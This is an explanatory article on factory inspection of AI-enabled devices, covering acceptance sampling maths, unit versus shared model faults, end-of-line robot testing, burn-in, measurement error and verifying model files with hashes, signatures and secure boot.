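# Factory inspection of AI-enabled devices and what it can show about their behaviour

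## What factory inspection checks, and how sampling works

Factory inspection checks materials, parts and finished products against a written specification before the products ship. It takes place when materials arrive, between stages of assembly, and on the complete product. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929), an early attempt to treat inspection mathematically, describes the broad purpose of inspection as controlling quality by "critical examinations at strategic points in the production process". An inspector might gauge a shaft, measure a resistance or look at a painted surface to determine whether the piece meets its specified limits.

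Home robots, cars, medical devices and toys now come off the same kind of production line with a trained model inside. A trained model is software that learns its behaviour from examples and makes decisions such as whether the thing ahead is a wall or a doorway. Inspection is very good at catching some faults in these products, such as a crooked camera, which is an ordinary manufacturing defect. But if the model mistakes glass for open air, that isn't a manufacturing defect, because the factory copied the model into every product exactly as intended.

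### Type tests, routine tests and sampling tests

Engineers sort product tests by how many units (single finished products) they cover and by what a pass is supposed to prove. In a type test, a manufacturer or laboratory checks a few units thoroughly to approve a design. The entry *type test* (2001) in Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines it as a conformity test on one or more items representative of the production. A routine test is short and covers every unit. Electropedia's *routine test* (1996) describes it as a test of "each individual machine" during or after manufacture. In a sampling test, the manufacturer checks some of the units in a batch and applies the result to the whole batch. The standard IEC 61318 has a separate clause for each of the three.

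Routine tests can be very narrow. IEC's *Audio, video and information technology equipment* (2025), the standard for electrical safety checks in production, contains two. One measures the resistance of the protective bonding, the conducting path that connects metal parts to earth. The other, the electric strength test, applies a test voltage across the insulation to check that it does not break down. The manufacturer keeps a record of the results. IEC says these procedures are for finding production and manufacturing errors, not for developing or verifying a product. A separate and much longer safety standard covers that work.

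Suppose the designers of a charging dock make its vents too small, so that the casing overheats after six hours of use. Every dock off the line has this fault, but every one can pass both tests because neither runs the dock for six hours. A type test that did would reveal the fault in the first dock tested. If an assembler left the earth wire loose in one dock in a thousand, however, the type test would miss it unless that dock happened to be the one tested.

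### Unit faults and shared faults

The loose wire is a unit fault, which is a defect in some manufactured units but not others. The small vents are a shared fault, which is a defect in the design, software or trained model and is therefore present in every unit that uses it. An inspector has to examine more units to find a unit fault, whereas a tester can look for a shared fault in a single unit but has to put it through more situations, because the fault shows only under certain conditions.

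Even before devices contained trained models, a software fault was shared by every unit running the same software. Training makes such faults harder to foresee. A trained model is a calculation with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers fix the general form of the calculation, feed it examples, and let an algorithm adjust the weights little by little until the outputs fit the examples well enough. The weights determine how the model turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as "closed door, two metres ahead". Because nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as rules, engineers cannot look up in the source code what a robot will do in front of a glass door. They find out what the model has learned mainly by running it.

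On the production line, the model's weights are a file that a station copies into each unit. If the copy is accurate, unit 9,000 computes with the same weights as unit 1.

How long a factory result stays true depends on where the model runs and whether it keeps learning. In many products the weights are stored on the device and stay fixed until the manufacturer sends an update, so a unit under test carries the model the customer will use on the first day. Other products send their inputs to a remote server. A talking toy may contain little more than a microphone, a loudspeaker and a radio, with the model on the company's computers. Inspectors can check the microphone, but the company can replace the model the day after the toy ships. In a third group of products, the model keeps learning in use, for instance from the habits of one household, so a model the manufacturer tested once becomes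 thousands of slightly different ones that no inspector has seen. Some products combine these arrangements, with a small model on the device for urgent decisions and a larger one on a server for conversation.

### An invented batch of home robots

A hypothetical factory batch of 10,000 home robots shows the difference between the two kinds of fault in numbers. The camera is misaligned in 50 of the robots (0.5%). All 10,000 carry the same model, fixed on the device. The model mistakes a closed glass door for an open passage, and the robot drives on, an average of once in 5,000 encounters with a glass door.

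The figure of one in 5,000 is an average over the operating conditions, meaning the situations the robot is designed to meet in use, weighted by how often each occurs. Glass doors differ in their frames, reflections and fingerprints, and robots approach them at different angles and in different light. The model gets the door right in nearly all of these encounters and wrong in a small remainder, perhaps when a low sun is behind clean glass. If each robot met one glass door a day, the batch as a whole would misjudge about two doors a day.

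Neither fault is visible from outside the carton. The buyer, a chain of shops, wants to know whether to take the batch.

### How acceptance sampling works

Acceptance sampling means inspecting a random sample from a batch and using the number of defects to decide whether to accept the whole batch. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the engineering statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), places the method halfway between no inspection and complete inspection. The page gives three reasons to use it: the test destroys the product, testing everything costs too much, or testing everything takes too long. The first reason applied to the US military's bullets in the Second World War, because test-firing every round would have left none to ship.

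The mathematics of sampling inspection predates the Second World War. Dodge and Romig's *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941) dates their first method to 1924 and a second to 1927, both for products of the Bell System, the American telephone company. Bell Laboratories staff then helped write the wartime sampling plans. *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982) recounts how those plans evolved into the American Military Standard 105D. Its international descendant is ISO 2859-1, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The current text, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), is the third edition and replaces the 1999 edition. "By attributes" means that each item either passes or fails.

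The procedure starts with a batch, which statisticians call a lot. All the pieces in it should be made under essentially the same conditions. Dodge and Romig suggested using an hour's, a half-day's or a day's output, and warned against mixing material likely to differ in quality. For an AI-enabled device, that warning also applies to software. If the factory changed the model's weights on Wednesday, the week's production is two batches for the purpose of testing the model, even if the robots look alike.

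ISO's scheme sets the sample size from the batch size and an "inspection level", which the parties choose according to how reliably they want to tell good batches from bad and how much they will pay for that. QCADVISOR's *Sample Size Table (ISO 2859-1)* (2023), a vendor's copy of the table in the previous edition, lists a sample of 200 for batches of 3,201 to 10,000 at general level II. For a batch of robots that size, level I would take 80 and level III 315. The sample grows far more slowly than the batch. At level II, a batch of half a million units or more requires a sample of only 1,250.

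Inspectors then have to draw the 200 at random. Dodge and Romig described mixing numbered chips, one for each piece, in a bowl and drawing from it. The arithmetic that follows depends on the draw being random. If a slipping fixture misaligned all 50 cameras on a Thursday afternoon, and the inspector took all 200 robots from the pallet nearest the door, which held Tuesday's output, the sample could not include a bad one.

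Finally, a sampling plan needs an acceptance number, usually written *c*, which is the largest number of defects in the sample at which the inspector still accepts the batch. In the robot example it is zero, so the shops take the batch if all 200 tested cameras pass. If even one fails, Dodge and Romig's procedure requires inspecting every remaining robot, and their later paper adds repairing or replacing the bad ones. In more elaborate plans, such as double sampling, a middling result on the first sample leads to a second, and the inspector decides based on the two combined.

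How often will this plan pass the batch with its 50 misaligned cameras? NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* gives the general formula. If a fraction *p* of the batch is defective and the sample has *n* items, the probability of acceptance is

$$P_a = \sum_{d=0}^{c} \frac{n!}{d!\,(n-d)!}\, p^d (1-p)^{n-d}$$

Each term of the sum is the probability of finding exactly *d* defects, and the sum covers every value of *d* that leads to acceptance. With *c* = 0 only one term remains, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance that every robot in the sample is good. Here that is 0.995²⁰⁰, or 36.7%. The formula assumes the batch is much larger than the sample. An exact calculation for a batch of 10,000 gives 36.3%.

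An inspector who checks a sample of 200 and allows no defects will therefore still accept this batch about 36% of the time. The sample contains one misaligned camera on average, but some samples contain several and others none. Batch size has little effect. With the same 0.5% defect rate, the inspector would accept a batch of a million 36.7% of the time.

Repeating the calculation for other defect rates gives the operating characteristic curve, which plots acceptance probability against defect rate. The table gives points on three such curves, all for a sample of 200 from the 10,000 robots.

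| Misaligned cameras in the batch | Accepted, no defect allowed | Accepted, one allowed | Accepted, two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1%) | 82% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 25 (0.25%) | 60% | 91% | 99% |
| 50 (0.5%) | 36% | 74% | 92% |
| 100 (1%) | 13% | 40% | 68% |
| 200 (2%) | 2% | 9% | 23% |

A perfect plan would accept every batch on the good side of some limit and refuse every batch on the bad side, so its curve would drop vertically at that limit. Real curves slope, which leaves both the producer and the consumer with some risk. The producer's risk is the probability that a batch of acceptable quality fails. The consumer's risk is the probability that a batch of unacceptable quality passes. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* gives typical values of 1% to 20% for either risk, and *Attribute Sampling Plans* reports that 5% for the producer and 10% for the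 consumer are customary.

By those customary values, the robot plan is strict towards the factory but still fairly loose towards the shops. A batch with just three misaligned cameras in 10,000 fails about 6% of the time, yet the chance of acceptance does not fall to 10% until about 113 cameras, a little over 1%, are misaligned. To reduce the consumer's risk to 10% for the actual batch, the inspector would have to test about 450 robots and accept the batch only if none were defective. With that larger sample, a batch with only five misaligned cameras would fail about one time in five.

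A larger sample that allows a few defects can give the same protection as a smaller one that allows none, while failing fewer acceptable lots and requiring less inspection overall. Dodge and Romig worked through lots of 1,000 pieces from a process with 0.45% defects, with a 10% risk of accepting a lot that was 3% defective. A sample of 75 with no defects allowed gave that protection, but 28.7% of the ordinary lots failed and the rest of each failed lot had to be inspected, which brought the average to 340 pieces inspected per lot. A sample of 170 with two defects allowed gave the same protection, but 4.2% of the ordinary lots failed and the average was 205 pieces.

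The consumer's risk of 36% is the chance that this particular bad batch is accepted. The share of accepted batches that are bad is a different figure, because it also depends on how often the factory makes a bad batch. Dodge and Romig deliberately left that frequency out of their definition of consumer's risk, reasoning that nobody can be sure a producer's performance will stay the same. NIST stresses that the purpose of sampling is to decide whether to accept a lot, not to estimate its quality.

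The long-run quality of the robots that shops receive depends on what happens to failed batches. Suppose the factory keeps sending batches with 50 misaligned cameras, and inspectors test every robot in each failed batch and clear out the bad ones. Then 36% of batches arrive with all 50 and the rest with none, an average of about 18 bad robots per batch, or 0.18%. By the formulas in NIST's handbook, the inspectors test about 6,400 robots per batch on average, far more than the sample of 200. The plan also delivers its worst average quality when the incoming defect rate is almost exactly 0.5%, as it is here. At lower rates there are fewer bad cameras to let through, and at higher rates more batches fail and are fully cleared.

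The best-known number in the field is the AQL, which the parties choose and then use to look up the sample size and acceptance number in tables. Older American standards called it the "acceptable quality level", and NIST still uses that name for the baseline defect rate at which the producer wants a high chance of acceptance. ISO now calls it the "acceptance quality limit" and describes it as the highest average percentage of defective items that counts as acceptable. An AQL of 1% therefore doesn't guarantee that every accepted batch has fewer than 1% defects.

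The protection comes largely from switching rules, which adjust inspection over many batches. Inspection becomes tighter or stops when defects increase, and samples shrink when quality stays good. ISO intends the standard for a continuing series of lots from one producer and one process, and a buyer who orders only one batch of robots gets no benefit from the switching rules. The 2026 edition also rewards good quality with skip-lot inspection, in which inspectors leave out some lots at random. *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (Vandenbemden, 2026), an April column by a member of an American standards committee, mentioned editorial errors that needed correction before publication, although ISO lists the edition as published in January.

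The arithmetic also assumes, as Dodge and Romig did, that the inspection never overlooks a defect. If the camera check missed one misaligned camera in ten, the chance of accepting the robot batch would rise from about 36% to about 41%. Dodge and Romig also thought that sampling might not be suitable for characteristics that are vital to a product's working and can feasibly be tested on every piece. Camera alignment in a robot that drives around a home is surely one of these. A factory that measured all 10,000 cameras without error would find all 50 misaligned ones.

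### Why more units are not more evidence about a shared model

Measuring every robot does not help find the glass door fault. Every robot has the same weights, so 100% of the batch is defective in this respect. If the test can reveal the fault, one robot is enough to show it, and if it can't, all 10,000 robots will pass. The number of robots sampled, which is central to acceptance sampling, therefore makes no difference here.

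What counts is the number of different encounters. Suppose the inspector takes the 200 sampled robots and sends each one towards a glass door once, varying the door, the light and the angle so that the encounters are independent draws from the operating conditions. Each encounter has a chance of 1 in 5,000 of being one the model gets wrong. The probability that at least one of the 200 goes wrong is

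$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{5000}\right)^{200} \approx 0.039$$

or about 4%. In the other 96% of cases the inspector sees 200 robots stop correctly in front of 200 doors. The formula contains the number of encounters and no number of robots. One robot that meets 200 varied doors has the same 4% chance of revealing the fault, and the same holds for any other way of sharing out the encounters.

| Robots | Encounters for each robot | Chance of revealing the model's fault |
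|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1, all different | 4% |
| 1 | 200, all different | 4% |
| 10,000 | 1, all different | 86% |
| 1 | 10,000, all different | 86% |
| 10,000 | 1, the same recorded scene for all | 0.02% at most |

The one real advantage of testing more robots is speed. If each door takes a minute, one robot running day and night would need about a week to encounter 10,000 doors, and a hundred robots would need under two hours. Cameras and motors also differ slightly between units, which varies the model's inputs a little, but this variation is uncontrolled and a weak substitute for varying the doors on purpose.

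The last row of the table is closest to ordinary factory practice. Production lines typically test every unit with the same fixture, lamp and picture, so that any difference in the result points to a difference in the unit. Suppose the line feeds each robot the same stored recording of a glass door, and the model is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Whether or not the first robot recognises the door, the other 9,999 good robots will give the same answer, because they perform the same calculation on the same numbers. If engineers picked the recording at random from the operating conditions, the first run would have 1 chance in 5,000 of exposing the fault, and the later runs would add nothing. In practice the chance is even lower, because engineers choose a recording that the approved model handles correctly, since otherwise every good robot would fail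 the test.

The later runs are still useful because repeating the same scene is a very good way to find faults in individual robots. If one robot answers differently from the others on an identical recording, something is wrong with it, perhaps a damaged file, an old version of the weights or a faulty chip.

Many real set-ups fall between the stored recording and the fully varied encounter. A physical glass door at the end of the line, under the same lamps all day, never gives quite the same image twice. Two hundred approaches to it provide more evidence than one encounter, but probably much less than 200 varied encounters would, because the test bay doesn't reproduce the low sun that makes the model fail. Some models are also not deterministic. A talking toy may use random numbers to choose its words, so the same question gets different answers. Repeating the question then shows how often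 the model goes wrong on that question, but not on others a child might ask.

The mathematics of acceptance sampling works for encounters as well as for robots. The encounter replaces the unit, the operating conditions replace the batch, and the binomial formula works as before, including for calculating how many trials are needed to bound a failure rate. The sample is harder to draw, however. To sample from 10,000 robots using Dodge and Romig's bowl, a tester numbers 10,000 chips, one for each serial number. No such list exists for the glass doors a robot might encounter, and a tester who writes one will tend to include the doors that the designers had already thought of.

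## What happens at the end-of-line test

The end-of-line test is the set of routine tests that a finished unit must pass before it ships. Checks begin much earlier, because a weak motor is far cheaper to replace on a bench than inside a finished robot. A robot from the example batch of 10,000 would go through parts inspection, electrical tests of its circuit boards, software installation, calibration, functional tests and a period of continuous running. Makers of humanoid robots have published some figures about these stages, which the press has often repeated, but none comes from an independent audit.

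### Parts and circuit boards

When a delivery of cameras, motors or castings arrives, inspectors compare dimensions, markings and some electrical or optical properties with the purchase specification. This catches wrong parts and badly made batches, but inspectors usually check only a random sample, so they can miss a rare defect. The American company Figure, which makes humanoid robots, claims to have qualified hundreds of suppliers against its incoming-inspection criteria. Some parts are important enough to test individually. According to *BotQ*, Figure's announcement of its factory, a robot there scans and tests every battery cell before the cells are assembled into packs.

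Counting parts can also reveal assembly mistakes. At a humanoid robot factory in Foshan, in southern China, a storage system weighs and counts parts and detects when even a single screw or washer is removed, according to People's Daily Online's *Humanoid robots fuel growth of related industries* (2026). If a worker takes out 40 screws and one is left in the tray at the end, the robot is probably missing a screw, which nobody would see from outside.

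A circuit board typically goes through two checks once its components are soldered on. First, a camera compares the solder and the position of each component with a stored image. Then a machine presses the board onto a bed of spring-loaded pins, and instruments check that the resistance, capacitance or voltage between chosen points falls between two limits. These checks find missing or wrong components, solder that bridges two contacts, and joints that don't conduct. A cracked joint that still touches at room temperature can pass. A board whose designer chose too small a capacitor can also pass, because the board matches its drawing.

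The company that sells the robot may not run these tests itself. The Chinese maker Unitree inspects every batch of custom parts on arrival but contracts out most of its circuit-board assembly, including inspection, according to its stock-market prospectus (宇树科技, *招股说明书*, 2026).

### Software and joint calibration

Once the robot has a working computer, a station copies the operating system, the control software and the model's weights onto it and assigns a serial number. The station then reads the files back to confirm that the copy is complete. A robot fails if its storage is damaged or the transfer was interrupted, but this check can't detect faults in the model itself, such as mistaking glass for open air.

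Next comes calibration, which measures how a particular sensor or joint differs from the design and stores a correction. For example, a joint's position sensor reports angles from an arbitrary zero. The station finds the true zero by holding the arm in a known pose with a jig, or by driving the joint gently against a mechanical stop, and the software stores the offset. The station then commands several other angles and measures how far the joint ends up from each. If the error is too large, the joint fails the test. Its sensor may be slipping on the shaft, or its gears may have too much play.

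Makers often test joints before attaching them to a robot. A full-size humanoid has roughly 20 to 30 joint modules, each with its own motor and gears. At Lingyi's factory in Beijing, workers test the temperature, speed, torque, current and voltage of each finished module, according to *北京・天津・河北初の年間1万台規模エンボディドAIロボット・スーパー工場を訪ねる* (2026), a report in the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online. The Pudong government's *World's first automated robot joints production line launched in Pudong* (2026) describes a line in Shanghai where the joint maker Eyou has combined assembly, automated calibration and performance testing. Calibration is harder to standardise for a whole robot. Li Deping of Jinan University told People's Daily Online that the industry has no unified standards for components, so each robot model needs its own calibration of motion and force control.

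### Cameras and radar in car plants

Car plants calibrate sensors in much the same way, but in far larger numbers. Systems that keep a car in its lane or brake for obstacles commonly rely on a camera behind the windscreen and a radar at the front. Small differences in the bracket, glass and bodywork mean no two cameras point in exactly the same direction.

The car rolls into a bay near the end of the line, and a mechanism centres it. Instruments at the wheels measure the thrust line, the direction the car travels when the driver steers straight ahead. A board with a black-and-white pattern stands at a known position relative to that line. The camera photographs the board, and software finds the corners of the pattern and compares their positions with where they would appear if the camera were mounted exactly as designed. The software uses the differences to calculate three angles: how far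 the camera points left or right, how far it points up or down, and how far it is rotated about its own axis. The car stores these angles and uses them to correct for the camera's misalignment from then on.

Radar needs a different target, usually a metal corner reflector made of three plates at right angles, which sends radar waves back towards their source. The station compares the direction in which the radar detects the reflector with its true direction, then stores an offset. On some designs, a technician turns an adjusting screw instead.

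The car passes if the measurement is clear and the correction falls within a permitted range. If it needs a larger correction, because of a bent bracket for example, it goes to repair. If a camera pointed one degree to the side and this was not corrected, the software would place an object 50 metres ahead almost 0.9 metres from its true position, about a quarter of a lane. Some manufacturers complete the calibration on the road instead, where the software works out the camera's angles from lane markings and the apparent movement of the scenery.

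Calibration therefore both detects and repairs small unit faults. The misaligned cameras in the robot example are those still outside the limit after calibration. But calibration can also create faults. If a forklift knocks the target board half a degree out of place, every car calibrated with it afterwards gets a precise but wrong correction, and measuring again with the same board won't reveal the error. This is still a unit fault, since cars from the neighbouring bay don't have it, but it may affect hundreds of cars in a row. Plants guard against it by surveying the targets and by regularly measuring a reference car whose correct angles they know.

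### Functional tests

A test computer or technician commands the finished robot to perform a fixed series of actions and measures the results. The home robot might drive forward one metre, turn around, detect the edge of a step and dock with its charger while the station records distances, times, motor currents and camera images. Each result must fall within set limits. Functional tests find the faults that arise when workers assemble working parts incorrectly, such as swapped cables, loose connectors and a microphone pinched behind a panel.

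The fullest public description of a humanoid robot's final inspection comes from the Foshan factory set up by Leju Robotics and Dongfang Precision. People's Daily Online reports that technicians give each robot a firm push to test its balance, and that the robot rotates its waist 180 degrees and flexes its joints. Engineers then simulate real-world conditions. The article doesn't give the force of the push or a limit on how far the robot may stagger. If technicians push by hand, some robots get an easier test than others, a problem the factory could avoid by using a swinging weight to push them all equally hard.

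Published reports count the Foshan tests more precisely than they describe them. Shenzhen Daily's *Leju, Dongfang Precision co-launch China's first mass production line for humanoid robots* (2026) reports 77 inspection and testing procedures. These include checks of balance, grip strength and reliability, according to Macao News' *Shenzhen launches China's first pilot production line for humanoid robots*. China Daily's *Shenzhen launches first humanoid robot production line* (2026) adds 41 scenario-based tests that simulate operating conditions.

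Leju does not appear to have published a list of the 41 scenarios in Chinese or English. CnTechPost's *Automated factory capable of building 1 robot every 30 minutes* (2026) calls them simulation tests covering 41 "working conditions". These could be temperatures and loads, which would mainly test the body, or tasks such as lifting a box from a shelf, which would also test the model, so we can learn very little from the number alone. The line is also new. Its stated capacity is 10,000 robots a year, but Leju sold only 577 full-size humanoids in 2025, according to the letter supporting its stock-market listing, 东方证券's *关于乐聚智能（深圳）股份有限公司首次公开发行股票并在创业板上市之上市保荐书* (2026).

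### Burn-in

Some faults show only after time, heat or vibration. Burn-in means running a unit for hours so that they appear in the factory and not in a customer's home. The robot repeats a set of movements while the station records temperatures, currents and error messages. The robot passes if it finishes without stopping and the readings stay within their limits. Burn-in can expose a cracked solder joint, a badly seated connector or a gearbox with too little grease.

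Whether burn-in helps depends on how the failure rate changes with age. Engineers often draw this as a "bathtub curve". The rate starts high as weak units fail, drops to a low and roughly constant level, then rises as parts wear out. Burn-in is meant to get units through the early period of high failure before they ship. If failures were equally likely in every hour of a robot's life, a robot that had survived ten hours would be no more reliable than a new one, and burn-in would only wear it out slightly.

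Suppose 100 robots in the example batch have a weak solder joint, and that these joints last an average of five hours in use, with the same chance of failing in each hour. The share that fails within *t* hours is

$$1 - e^{-t/5}$$

A two-hour burn-in would find about 33 of the 100 robots, and a ten-hour one about 86. The longer test needs more floor space. If a line completes a robot every 30 minutes, the rate Leju and Dongfang claim for Foshan, it would have four robots under test at any moment with a two-hour burn-in and 20 with a ten-hour one.

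Published burn-in times differ. At the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics (X-Humanoid), staff test each part of an assembled robot for one to three hours and then run a two-hour endurance test, according to Beijing Daily's *Beijing Welcomes Its First Pilot-Scale Test Platform for Humanoid Robots* (2026). Lingyi's production manager told 人民網日本語版 that each robot goes through about 200 functional and ageing tests over eight to ten hours, including continuous walking, running and dancing. Figure gives cycles instead of hours, and its robots complete thousands of them by squatting, jogging and doing shoulder presses.

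| Production line | Published number of tests | Published length of testing | Movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leju and Dongfang, Foshan | 77 inspections and 41 scenario tests | None | Recovering from a push, turning the waist, flexing joints |
| Figure | Over 50 inspection points during assembly, over 80 functional tests | Thousands of cycles | Squats, shoulder presses, jogging |
| Lingyi, Beijing | About 200 functional and ageing tests | 8 to 10 hours in total | Walking, running, dancing |
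| X-Humanoid, Beijing | None | 1 to 3 hours for each part, then 2 hours | None |

The counts in the table are hard to compare because one factory might count a test of all the joints as one test, while another might count it as 28. Lingyi's manager described the running test as a check of fatigue and durability, but a ten-hour run does not show that a joint will last five years. Wear that takes years to develop needs a different kind of test. Figure has a separate reliability team that uses ovens and dedicated joint testers to age its hardware quickly. This kind of test can find a fault shared by every robot, such as a gear that wears out too soon.

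### The stored record

Each station saves its results under the robot's serial number. A good record includes the measured values, the limits in force that day, the software version, the station, the time and the serial numbers of the parts inside. Figure describes a database of test data for every component, linked to software that tracks which parts went into which robot. Beijing Daily reports that X-Humanoid gives each of the more than 1,000 parts in a robot its own identity code.

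Recorded test results can help engineers find other faulty robots, though recording a result doesn't find a fault in the robot being tested. If a customer returns a robot with a misaligned camera, the record may show that it was one of 50 that came from a particular fixture on a Thursday afternoon. Measured values are much more useful for this than pass results alone. If camera corrections rise from 0.1 to 0.4 degrees over a week, every robot would pass a limit of 0.5 degrees, but plotting the corrections would show that something on the line is coming loose.

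### Measurement error and test limits

Test stations give slightly different readings when they measure the same unit twice. Suppose a camera is allowed to point up to 0.5 degrees to either side, and the station's readings scatter around the true angle in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees. A good camera at 0.45 degrees will then fail about 31% of the time because its reading is above 0.5, and a bad one at 0.6 degrees will pass about 16% of the time because its reading is below 0.5.

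The factory can set the test limit tighter than the specification, for instance at 0.4 degrees. The bad camera then passes only about 2% of the time, but the good one fails about 69% of the time. Moving the limit reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. To reduce both, the factory needs a more accurate test station or a production process that makes fewer cameras near the limit.

Accuracy claims for a production line are hard to judge without knowing the gauge's error and the share of assemblies that the factory measures. Qiu (2026), in *Automated humanoids production line in place*, reports that the Foshan line holds assembly errors within 0.02 millimetres for the most precise transmission components. To check that, the factory would need a gauge whose error is a small fraction of 0.02 millimetres. The published claim includes neither the gauge's error nor the share of assemblies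 measured.

### Escapes, false rejects and first-pass yield

The technical director of the Foshan factory told People's Daily Online that testing is there to ensure "no product with potential defects reaches the market". Any station with measurement error falls short of that. A defective unit that passes is an escape, and a good unit that fails is a false reject. Suppose the camera station misses 10% of the defective robots and rejects 2% of the good ones. Applied to the example batch, it gives these results:

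| | Passed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned camera | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Good camera | 9,751 | 199 | 9,950 |
| All robots | 9,756 | 244 | 10,000 |

Five defective robots ship instead of 50. But more than four out of five rejected robots are good, even though the station passes 98% of good robots, because good robots far outnumber defective ones. A repair technician who opens one robot after another and finds nothing wrong may start to distrust the station.

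The factory could retest the rejected robots and ship any that pass. If errors on the two tests are independent, this cuts the false rejects from 199 to about 4. But it also gives each rejected robot that is defective a second chance to pass, so the expected number of escapes rises from 5 to 9.5. Using a different, more accurate test for the rejected robots would avoid much of this problem.

First-pass yield is the share of units that pass without repair or retest. The camera station has a first-pass yield of 97.6%. If the station broke and passed every robot, its yield would rise to 100% and all 50 defective robots would ship.

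Small rates of false rejection add up over many tests. If a good robot has to pass 80 independent tests, each of which wrongly rejects 0.25% of good robots, the chance that it fails at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0025)^{80} \approx 0.18$$

So 18% of good robots would fail, and the first-pass yield would be 82% even if no robot had a defect. If one poor fixture caused several of the false rejects in the same robots, a smaller share of good robots would fail.

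Figure reports over 80 functional tests per robot and a first-pass yield above 80% at the end of the line, improving weekly. That yield is about what the calculation gives for a factory that makes only good robots, but a factory would also get it if almost a fifth of its robots had real faults and its tests never rejected a good one. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Figure could raise the yield by improving assembly, making the test stations more accurate or just widening the test limits, though wider limits would let more defects through. To interpret the yield, an outsider would need to know how many of the rejected robots had a real fault and how many faults customers found later.

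Figure's battery line has a much higher first-pass yield, 99.3%, but a battery pack is a simpler product. A robot that went through 30 independent stages, each with a 99.3% yield, would pass all of them on the first attempt only 81% of the time.

### What a pass shows about learned behaviour

Some end-of-line tests run a trained model. A humanoid that recovers from a push or jogs for an hour may be using a learned controller to move its joints. If so, a pass is evidence that the model works with that particular body. The evidence covers only a few commanded motions on a factory floor, and repeating the test on every robot adds little to what the first test showed about the model.

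Figure's controller is an example of what such tests can miss. System 0, the model that controls the robot's whole body, originally had no camera input. Figure says the robot walked confidently on flat ground but needed hand-tuned modes and an operator's intervention on stairs and ramps. The company has since trained a version that uses the cameras and can climb stairs. Both versions could presumably complete a burn-in of squats and jogging on a level floor, and a station that recorded only temperatures, currents and falls might give them the same result.

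Scenario tests could reveal more, depending on which scenarios they include. If Leju had drawn its 41 scenarios at random from all the situations its robots will meet, the tests would have about a 0.8% chance of revealing a fault that appears once in 5,000 situations. The home robot from the example batch can pass every test, with an aligned camera and working joints, without ever having faced a glass door.

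## Checking that each unit carries the approved software and model

A robot with last month's model could drive, dock and recover from a push as well as one with the approved model, so a factory needs a separate check of which software and weights each robot carries. The read-back check at installation would pass a complete copy of the wrong file, so stronger checks compare the files with the ones the manufacturer approved for release.

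These checks establish which model a unit carries but don't measure how good that model is. If the approved model mistakes one glass door in 5,000 for an open passage, and all 10,000 robots in the example batch pass, then they all have this fault.

### Hashes

A cryptographic hash is a short number that a computer calculates from a file's entire content. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 digits from 0 to 9 and a to f. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing any part of the file gives an unrelated one.

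A model with one weight could be stored in a file that contains only the character 1. The file's SHA-256 hash begins 6b86b273. If the weight changes to 2, the hash begins d4735e3a. The two full hashes have the same digit in 3 of the 64 positions, and two random hashes would match in 4 on average. In a file with a billion weights, the hash changes about as much if one weight changes in its last decimal place.

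When the manufacturer approves a release, an engineer calculates the hash of the weights file and stores it in the factory's database. On the line, a station reads the file back from each robot, calculates its hash and compares it with the stored one. At 500 megabytes a second, a four-gigabyte file takes eight seconds, so the factory can check every robot rather than a sample. The chance that a wrong file matches by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

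The station should calculate the hash itself rather than rely on the robot's software to report it, because altered software could report the approved value.

A hash mismatch doesn't show how much the behaviour has changed. A tiny change to one weight might never alter an answer, and saving the same weights in a different file format changes the hash but not the behaviour. The factory should still stop the robot, because the test evidence is for the approved file.

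### Files besides the weights

Two robots with identical weights can behave differently if something else between the camera and the motors differs. The table lists changes that a hash of the weights alone would miss.

| Item | What it does | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing code | Resizes and rescales the camera image before the model receives it | Swaps the red and blue parts of the image |
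| Thresholds | Turn the model's scores into decisions | The robot stops at an obstacle score of 0.8 instead of 0.3 |
| Prompts | Give a language model its standing instructions | A talking toy loses an instruction to avoid a subject |
| Calibration tables | Correct for the position of each camera and joint | The robot has another robot's camera angles |
| Compiler version | Determines how the model becomes instructions for the chip | The chip adds numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding |

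Most of these items are the same in every robot, so the factory can compare each item's hash with a single approved hash. Calibration tables differ between robots. For these, a station can check that the values fall within the permitted range, then hash the table together with the robot's serial number and store the result. A later inspection can show whether the table has changed or came from a different robot.

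The compiler is easy to overlook because it stays on the engineers' computers and only the compiled file goes onto the robot. The factory should therefore hash that file and record which compiler version produced it. Even with identical files, two chips can compute slightly different outputs.

The manufacturer can write a manifest that lists the name and hash of every shared file. If a file changes, its hash will no longer match the one in the manifest.

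### Signatures, secure boot and remote attestation

An intruder who can replace a file on the robot can probably also replace a manifest stored next to it. A digital signature makes such a replacement detectable. The manufacturer signs the manifest with a private key, which it keeps secret because only that key can produce a valid signature. It puts a matching public key in every robot, and anyone with that key can check the signature.

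A toy version of RSA, a common signature method, shows the arithmetic. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the hash of the manifest is 4. The manufacturer raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, the robot raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash. If someone alters the manifest so that its hash becomes 5, the signature no longer matches, and making a new one requires the private key. Anyone could work out the 7 from numbers this small, so real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits.

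A valid signature shows that the manufacturer signed the files, but the manufacturer signed earlier releases too. If the factory switches to a new model on Wednesday and one station keeps installing Tuesday's files, the signatures on those files will still be valid. The station therefore also has to compare the manifest with the one approved for that batch.

Secure boot uses signatures to control what a device can run. The chip's read-only memory holds a small program and the public key or its hash. When the robot starts, this program checks the signature on the next piece of software and runs it only if the signature is valid. That software checks the operating system in the same way, and the operating system can then check the control software and the weights. If the designers end these checks at the operating system, the robot can start normally with unsigned weights.

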